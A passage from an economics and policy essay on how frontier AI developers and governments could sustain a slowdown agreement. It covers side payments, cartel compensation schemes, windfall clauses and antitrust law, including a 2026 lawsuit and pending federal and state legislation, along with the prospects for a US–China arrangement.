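These stakes affect Google's and Amazon's incentives much more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google and so no similar reason to welcome Google's success. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the two investors' shares generally carry no votes, while a separate entity, Founder LLC, was to hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power. Google can choose to compete less aggressively with Anthropic, but it generally can't use its shares to vote for Anthropic to do the same.

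Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to buy Anthropic shares, and both have invested in OpenAI. An investor in both companies gains little when one merely takes customers from the other. Economists disagree about whether such investors soften competition. In a 2018 study of American airlines, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that having large shareholders in common had raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone attributed the correlation to the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, and found no effect of ownership itself.

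The airline dispute is mostly about investment funds, which have to influence managers from outside. Google runs a competing developer and can act on its stake directly. That stake could therefore soften rivalry whichever side is right about airlines, but only if DeepMind's leaders care about the value of Google's investments.

Equity has an advantage as a side payment because its value adjusts if the parties misjudge their gains. Suppose B gains 1 from the deal and counts half of A's net gain as a loss to itself. A expects to gain 6 and pays B a fixed 2, but then gains 12. A ends up with 10 and B with 3, which B values at 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, so it wants to leave. If A had instead given B a third of its gain, A would have 8 and B would have 5, which B would value at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. The parties would need to stop B from selling the shares, since shares it can sell are another form of cash.

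### How cartels compensated their members

Cartels are groups of rivals that divided up a limit and had to enforce it without a court. Prosecutors have since uncovered the methods many of them used. But cartels are conspiracies to overcharge customers, and nobody should take them as a model for a slowdown agreement.

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe similar schemes in citric acid, vitamins, and lysine, an additive for animal feed. The five main lysine producers agreed on a sales quota for each company. Every month, they reported their sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who compiled a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less.

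The citric acid producers based each company's market share on its average sales over the previous three years, so no company could inflate its share with ambitious plans. They also hired Swiss auditors to check the reported sales. In November 1991 the producers decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it appears to have done so.

The International Steel Agreement of 1926 used money instead of purchases. A country paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

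When rivals mind each other's gains, compensation paid to a rival can deter racing with a smaller payment than a fine paid to the government. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if a developer races for one round while its rival slows down, the developer gains 1 and the rival loses 2, an outcome the developer values at 1 + 2r. A fine must be at least 1 + 2r to deter it. Compensation of (1 + 2r)/(1 + r) is enough, because each unit paid to the rival hurts the developer by 1 + r.

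| Weight r | Fine needed | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

Even a developer with an r of 1, which the threat of renewed racing would never deter, would comply if it were certain to have to pay its rival 1.5 for a breach. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the required payments would double. Splitting the compensation among several rivals would weaken the deterrent, because each rival would gain less.

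A company that has to pay for exceeding its quota has a reason to lie about its sales. Ajinomoto, which kept the lysine scorecard, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5 per cent of its worldwide quota for 1992. Another producer, Cheil, later admitted giving the others misleading figures. The cartel nevertheless largely achieved its aims.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain how a cartel can keep most reports honest. In their model, the cartel is more likely to collapse when members report lower total sales, which gives members that value its future a reason not to under-report. This works only if total demand is fairly predictable, because otherwise honest companies would too often have to abandon the cartel after a bad month. If there are five companies and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the top of the range must be less than 1.67 times the bottom.

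Honest reporting is much easier to sustain if everyone knows the total. Developers may have this advantage over cartels, since chip makers know how many chips they have sold. If the members bought chips equivalent to 10 million H100s but reported only 9.5 million in total, they would know that somebody had lied, though not who. There would be no similar outside figure for checking how much of that compute the members used for research.

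Evidence on how long cartels last is mixed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found an average of about five years across earlier studies, but many cartels collapsed within one year. *Evaluating Leniency* (Zhou) cites an average of eight years for a sample from the 1990s. These figures come mostly from discovered cartels, and those that remain secret may last longer.

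*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined what kept cartels together, using 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A third of them compensated members whose sales differed from the plan, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against members suspected of cheating were significantly more likely to collapse on their own. Compensation may have helped cartels last, but members who got on well may also have found it easier to agree on compensation, and retaliation may have been a symptom of a cartel that was already failing.

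*Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* tried to determine whether exchanging reports and making payments caused cartels to last longer, using 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered. Cartels that did both did not last significantly longer than others. They did appear to last longer after the study used differences in the members' languages to correct for which cartels chose such schemes. The correction is open to doubt, because language differences may also make it harder for companies to cooperate in other ways.

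Developers can make more use of the finding that a compensation scheme lets members punish a breach too small to justify ending the agreement.

### Promises to share the prize

Developers could also promise in advance to reduce the difference between winning and losing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

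The charter adds that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal. Taken literally, this means OpenAI's r towards such a project is zero or even negative. A leader that believed the promise could slow down and take precautions without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have reason to exaggerate its progress, and OpenAI would have reason to doubt the rival's claims. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, at least one developer may already meet the timing condition, but OpenAI could reply that it is just as close.

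OpenAI also seems to give the promise less importance now. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not repeat it, an omission Euronews (2026) also noted. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This would be compatible with a joint slowdown but does not commit OpenAI to give way. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

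*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would donate $488 billion. If it had only a 1 per cent chance of earning that much, the commitment would cost it about $650 million in present value.

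The donations would go to the public and not to competitors, so a developer would have to give up more to satisfy a rival than if it paid the rival directly. In the example where A gains 6 and B gains 1, A would have to donate at least 4 before B accepted, compared with a payment of 1.33 to B itself. If B lost from the deal, no donation by A could persuade B to accept.

A windfall clause could still make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, narrowing the gap between winning and losing lowers enmity and lets the leader take more precautions. If the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, then without a clause the leader chooses precautions that give a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

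| What developers pledge | How they value donated money compared with money the winner keeps | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half the prize | 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Half the prize | 10% | 28% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The whole prize | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the developers care about the causes that would receive the money, a generous pledge can benefit both by making a disaster less likely. If they care little about those causes, the same pledge leaves both worse off. Letting developers help choose the causes could therefore matter as much as the percentage pledged. The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would reduce the risk only slightly. A company that earned $5 trillion would give away about a tenth of it, which would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 25 to 27 per cent.

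Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. No signatory would then risk losing investors to a competitor that hadn't signed, but a single refusal would keep the clause from taking effect for anyone.

### Paying a laggard not to race

Governments might use side payments to persuade a rival country to give up its frontier programme. Suppose China stopped developing frontier models while the United States continued, and as a result the United States gained 12 and China lost 2. With an r of 0.5 on both sides, China would accept a payment of 5.3 or more, which is at least 44 per cent of the American gain. The United States would pay up to 8.7.

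*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. Money for clean energy or access to medical AI would normally count as benefit-sharing, while a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models would count as power-sharing. According to the post, benefits alone are unlikely to persuade China to stop. A payment of nearly half the American gain would probably shift the balance of power whatever form it took.

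In some cases, China would pay the United States. In the earlier example where a slowdown stopped the American lead from growing, the United States gained 4 and China gained 16. China could have secured American consent with a payment worth between 2.7 and 9.3, perhaps in guaranteed supplies of rare-earth metals or in trade concessions.

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two countries doing research that may eventually produce transformative AI. Either country can cause accidents that harm both. As a side payment, the leader offers to share one older discovery each time it makes a new one, as long as the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the agreement, both race. Under the agreement, the laggard makes steady progress without doing research, the leader stays the same distance ahead, and fewer accidents happen because only one country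 is experimenting.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Raising the stakes can help, because the leader then has more to lose if a close laggard starts racing again.

Sharing knowledge sometimes works where cash would fail. A leader that pays cash keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat. Suppose the leader would stop paying once it was five discoveries ahead. The laggard would see this coming and start racing at a gap of four. The leader would expect that and stop paying at three, and by the same reasoning the bargain would never begin. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race. But Stafford and Trager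 also find cases where only cash works.

Stafford and Trager first assume that each side can see what the other does, then remove this assumption for one side at a time. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, the bargain survives when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely and severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule, though the bargain may break down when it has nothing new to share. Both results hold only for some parameter values in the model, and Stafford and Trager do not analyse a bargain in which neither side can see the other. Their work therefore supports accepting imperfect verification, but not going without verification altogether.

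The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of a side payment. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a treaty that would only have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

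It is less clear how much the help contributed. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping members and also helped some countries that stayed out. Countries under the American or Soviet nuclear umbrella had less need for their own weapons in any case. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb.

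Knowledge is a weaker inducement for Chinese AI developers than it was for those countries, because the developers can already learn a great deal from published research, open-weight models and the outputs of American models. A leader would have to offer them something better than what they can copy. Offering side payments only to rivals close enough to race would also encourage others to become a threat, so the leader should settle the terms before potential laggards have invested in catching up.

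### Who pays first

If A pays everything up front, B can take the money and resume racing, but if B has to slow down first, A may never pay. Instalments limit what either can lose at one time, which is why *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps. China, for example, could halt its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States stopped paying.

The size of each instalment also affects how long the agreement lasts. Suppose the deal that brings A 6 and B 1 repeats every year. If A pays 1.4 a year, A values each year of the deal at 3.4, but B values it at only 0.1. B signs, but almost any temptation would make it leave. If A pays 2.5, both value each year at 1.75. A developer that bargains its rival down to the smallest acceptable payment may therefore lose the agreement.

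Even regular instalments can strengthen a rival that later defects. If B saves 2.5 a year for four years, it will have 10 to spend on compute when it leaves. A can reduce this danger by paying with things it can take back. It could rent B compute in its own data centres, as SpaceXAI does for Anthropic, or give B access to its models, and withdraw either if B breached the agreement. B would want protection against being cut off without cause, so a third party should decide whether a breach has occurred.

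Compensation for breaches raises a similar problem. The threat of renewed racing does not deter a developer with a high r, so such a developer would not pay compensation merely to preserve the agreement. The parties would have to put the money in escrow, meaning that a neutral third party holds it from the start. Companies could use a bank and rely on the courts. The United States and China would have to find a third country that both trusted to hold the assets and neither could intimidate.

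No deposit would deter a developer that expected a breach to bring it lasting dominance. Promises to share the prize afterwards might also fail, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company could deliberately break a windfall clause. Shares in a company that no government could control might likewise be worthless to their owners. Those who most fear a rival's dominance would therefore value these promises least.

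A developer might still accept a payment that made it harder to attack. In the example based on Powell's model, the deal became possible once an attack would cost B more than 1.6. B could raise that cost by giving A better defences against cyberattacks before the deal took effect. Unlike cash, those defences would do little to help A overtake B, and they would still protect A if B broke its word. They might not protect A for long if B's AI kept improving, so B would have to keep updating them or accept a limit on its own progress.

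## Securing legal permission and an enforcer

A developer that paid an American rival to slow down might be breaking the law. As of December 2026, developers faced more legal risk under American law if they agreed to slow down than if they raced. States can sign any arms treaty because no higher authority can forbid it, but companies are subject to governments, which can punish them for making an agreement or for breaking one.

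### How antitrust law treats a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

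A good motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. A company that relied on that leniency would be taking a large risk, since successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost 50 million subscribers $5 a month each, the damages would be $4.5 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

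Antitrust law also covers agreements to hold back research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard, whereas AI developers would hold back research to have time to build safeguards, but in both cases rivals agree not to compete on innovation.

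Courts usually judge exchanges of sensitive data by the rule of reason. They are more suspicious when the market has few companies and the data are recent and specific. Until 2023, federal guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, gave a rough idea of what was safe. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, none contributing over 25 per cent of any figure. Fortnightly disclosures of compute by the five leading developers would have failed this test because the data would have been too recent and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more than 25 per cent of the total in December 2025. An auditor that reported only whether each developer had kept to its limit would reveal much less.

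The Supreme Court ruled on side payments in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). The maker of AndroGel, a testosterone gel, had sued companies that planned to sell cheaper copies. In the settlement, it paid them millions of dollars and they agreed to stay out of the market until 2015. The Court held that such payments can violate antitrust law even when a patent is involved, because the companies may be sharing profits that competition would have passed on to customers. But it refused to presume that the payments were illegal and told lower courts to use the rule of reason.

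AI developers would probably have a weaker defence than the drug companies. A valid patent might have kept the copies off the market anyway, but no developer has a patent that could keep its rivals out of frontier AI. A closer precedent may be a 1990 case in which one bar exam course provider paid another to stay out of Georgia. The Supreme Court found that agreement illegal per se.

### Whether developers could lawfully pause

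Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What holds a developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | Its own policy and public pressure |
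| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | The contract with the auditor |
| The developers sign an agreement with each other | High | Very little, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low | Legal penalties |

In the first three rows, the risk rises with the strength of the commitment between rivals. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and consequences for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed. The shared auditor only partly solves this problem, because one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

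The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation, which the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to do together.

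The case looks weak on the public facts. Plaintiffs have to show an agreement, not just similar behaviour, and the endorsements named no rate of progress, starting date or penalty. But an effective slowdown agreement would contain all three, so the companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about making one.

This helps explain why Altman and Amodei disagree. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety just after promising to admit embedded evaluators, which a company can do alone. Companies can also do some joint work under present law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranges for its members to share safety information. Amodei also wanted common limits on the rate of progress, and wrote that the government should mediate discussions between companies "or at least enable" them.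 Altman is right that companies can take some measures now, but a binding limit needs government support, as Amodei says. Altman may not disagree, since Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July he backed legislation to slow AI development.

### Routes to permission

The easiest route to legal permission is guidance from the antitrust agencies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since asked the public how to replace them. New guidelines could describe the kinds of pause that the agencies would judge by the rule of reason.

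A group of developers could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought such guidance would be useful. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. A letter is enough for shared testing but probably not for a pause that costs customers billions.

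An exemption would give more protection. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Another possible model is a 1984 law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. But as written, it generally does not protect an agreement to restrict each partner's own research, as a slowdown agreement would.

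The president could act without Congress under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors when there may be a threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, but the administration seems unlikely to use it for a slowdown. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

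Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A state could also impose such a requirement. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales, because the Sherman Act does not forbid limits that a state itself imposes. California, where most of the leading developers are based, could in principle order and supervise a slowdown, unless Congress overrode it.

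Congress could make side payments lawful by issuing a limited number of permits for research compute and letting developers trade them, as power stations have traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide. A developer that wanted to grow would pay one that was willing to shrink. Relative concern could distort this trade. If a permit is worth 8 to A's business and 10 to B's, and A's r is 0.5, A would pay up to 13 (8 plus half of 10) to keep it from B. Limiting how many permits one company may hold would reduce this danger.

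### What a government can enforce

A law would solve several problems that developers can't solve by themselves. Any large developer can block a voluntary slowdown by refusing to sign, but to block a law it has to persuade legislators. A law would also bring in the last holdout, which makes the slowdown more attractive to the others. In the earlier example with five developers and an r of 0.8, including the last holdout halved the safety benefit that the others needed to justify slowing down.

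Fines can also deter developers that the threat of renewed racing does not, if the fines are large enough to offset the chance that inspectors miss a breach. No fine would deter a developer that expected to become too powerful to punish, so the government would also need the power to stop a training run.

American developers therefore need not operate under anarchy, although in 2026 they largely did. The states Oye describes cannot hand control over their conduct to a higher authority, but the companies already have a government above them, which has chosen not to set a limit. That government also partly addresses Grieco's concern that nobody protects the weak from the strong. It can prosecute a company that steals a rival's models or abuses a monopoly, but it does not protect a developer from losing to a rival that breaks no law.

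However, the enforcer may favour some developers over others. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, and an official who could block any model might use that power against a company the president disliked. Developers would then worry about rivals gaining more than they do from the regulator's decisions, as well as from the agreement. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, but through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions.

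### What the law required in December 2026

The one-page White House Accord has almost no legal force. It has no penalties of its own, and signing it does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval does not excuse an illegal agreement. The Accord might still have some indirect effect because the FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers. That could include a company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord but secretly didn't.

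State law is stronger. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026), an OpenAI statement, lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have advanced legislation on frontier safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though it doesn't limit the speed of AI development. If Anthropic put its 14-day waiting period into its framework, California could fine it for using a model before the period ended. Developers that each decided independently to adopt the same wait would face much less antitrust risk than if they signed an agreement.

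The commitment would still be weak. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Congress had passed nothing comparable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be more transparent, report incidents and admit outside auditors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models, though companies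 could appeal to a federal court.

Neither set of terms would limit how fast developers improve their models. Power over releases would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build its successor, the danger that Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes another Amodei proposal, which would bar developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. At the beginning of December, both were still proposals in an essay.

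The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. An earlier House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode state laws without setting a speed limit, states could lose the power to set one. Amodei opposes a broad override, and Mowshowitz would accept only a very narrow one.

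A federal law may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor who expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The president has so far preferred requests. Semafor reported that a June order, for example, asked companies for 30 days' notice of powerful new models.

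### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep them in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make everyone adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also expects the industry to capture embedded evaluators, who would either earn far less than the people they watch or depend on the same funders. He argues that bank supervisors can do such work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

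The request for an antitrust exemption has attracted even more suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask both for safety regulation and for permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption lasts only until regulation takes effect, because companies would not need to agree on a limit that the law already set. Congress could test the companies' sincerity by offering a narrow exemption that did not cover agreements on prices and expired after a year or two.

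One reply to the charge of entrenchment is that Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes. If auditing cost $10 million a year, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but only about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion. Exempting small companies therefore removes much of the problem. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to comply, but by then it would be spending billions on compute, which is a much greater barrier to entry than an audit.

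The exemption does not resolve the objection to the speed limit itself. Critics should be more suspicious of a leading company if it opposes a fixed ceiling on capability and supports only rules that preserve its lead, such as equal waiting periods or a freeze on compute.

Amodei supports some policies that would burden Anthropic. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have obeyed every safety law, and he would let states impose stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably ask for the opposite. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public, though Karpf had written in September that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. The danger of entrenchment is a good reason for Congress to write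 the rules without letting the leading developers choose them, but it doesn't justify leaving the industry unregulated.

### Why anarchy returns between the United States and China

No legislature can limit the pace of AI development in both the United States and China, and no court can fine either country for breaking such a limit. Each would have to detect and respond to breaches itself, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and nobody would protect it if the other gained a decisive lead. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the American government's 2025 action plan, which described AI as "a race to achieve global dominance", though the article's title suggests that the government's approach has since become more cautious.

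The United States cannot credibly promise China that American companies will slow down unless it has the legal power to make them. Embedded evaluators and a legal speed limit would give it that power and give American negotiators something to offer. China would still need its own way to verify that the United States was enforcing the limit.

The 2026 contacts provide much less than this, mainly the incident hotline that the White House took steps to set up during President Xi's visit. If a swarm of AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, the first government could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident before the second retaliated. The hotline would not limit anyone's compute or reveal a breach that a government wanted to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit long-range missiles.

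Until there is an agreement with China, Congress could make an American speed limit depend on China's progress. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let the United States, Britain and Japan exceed their limits if a country outside the agreement built enough ships to threaten them. A similar clause could relax the speed limit if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. Developers that feared losing the lead would find such a law easier to accept. The law would have to specify how to measure the gap, because estimates in 2026 ranged from about three to nine months.
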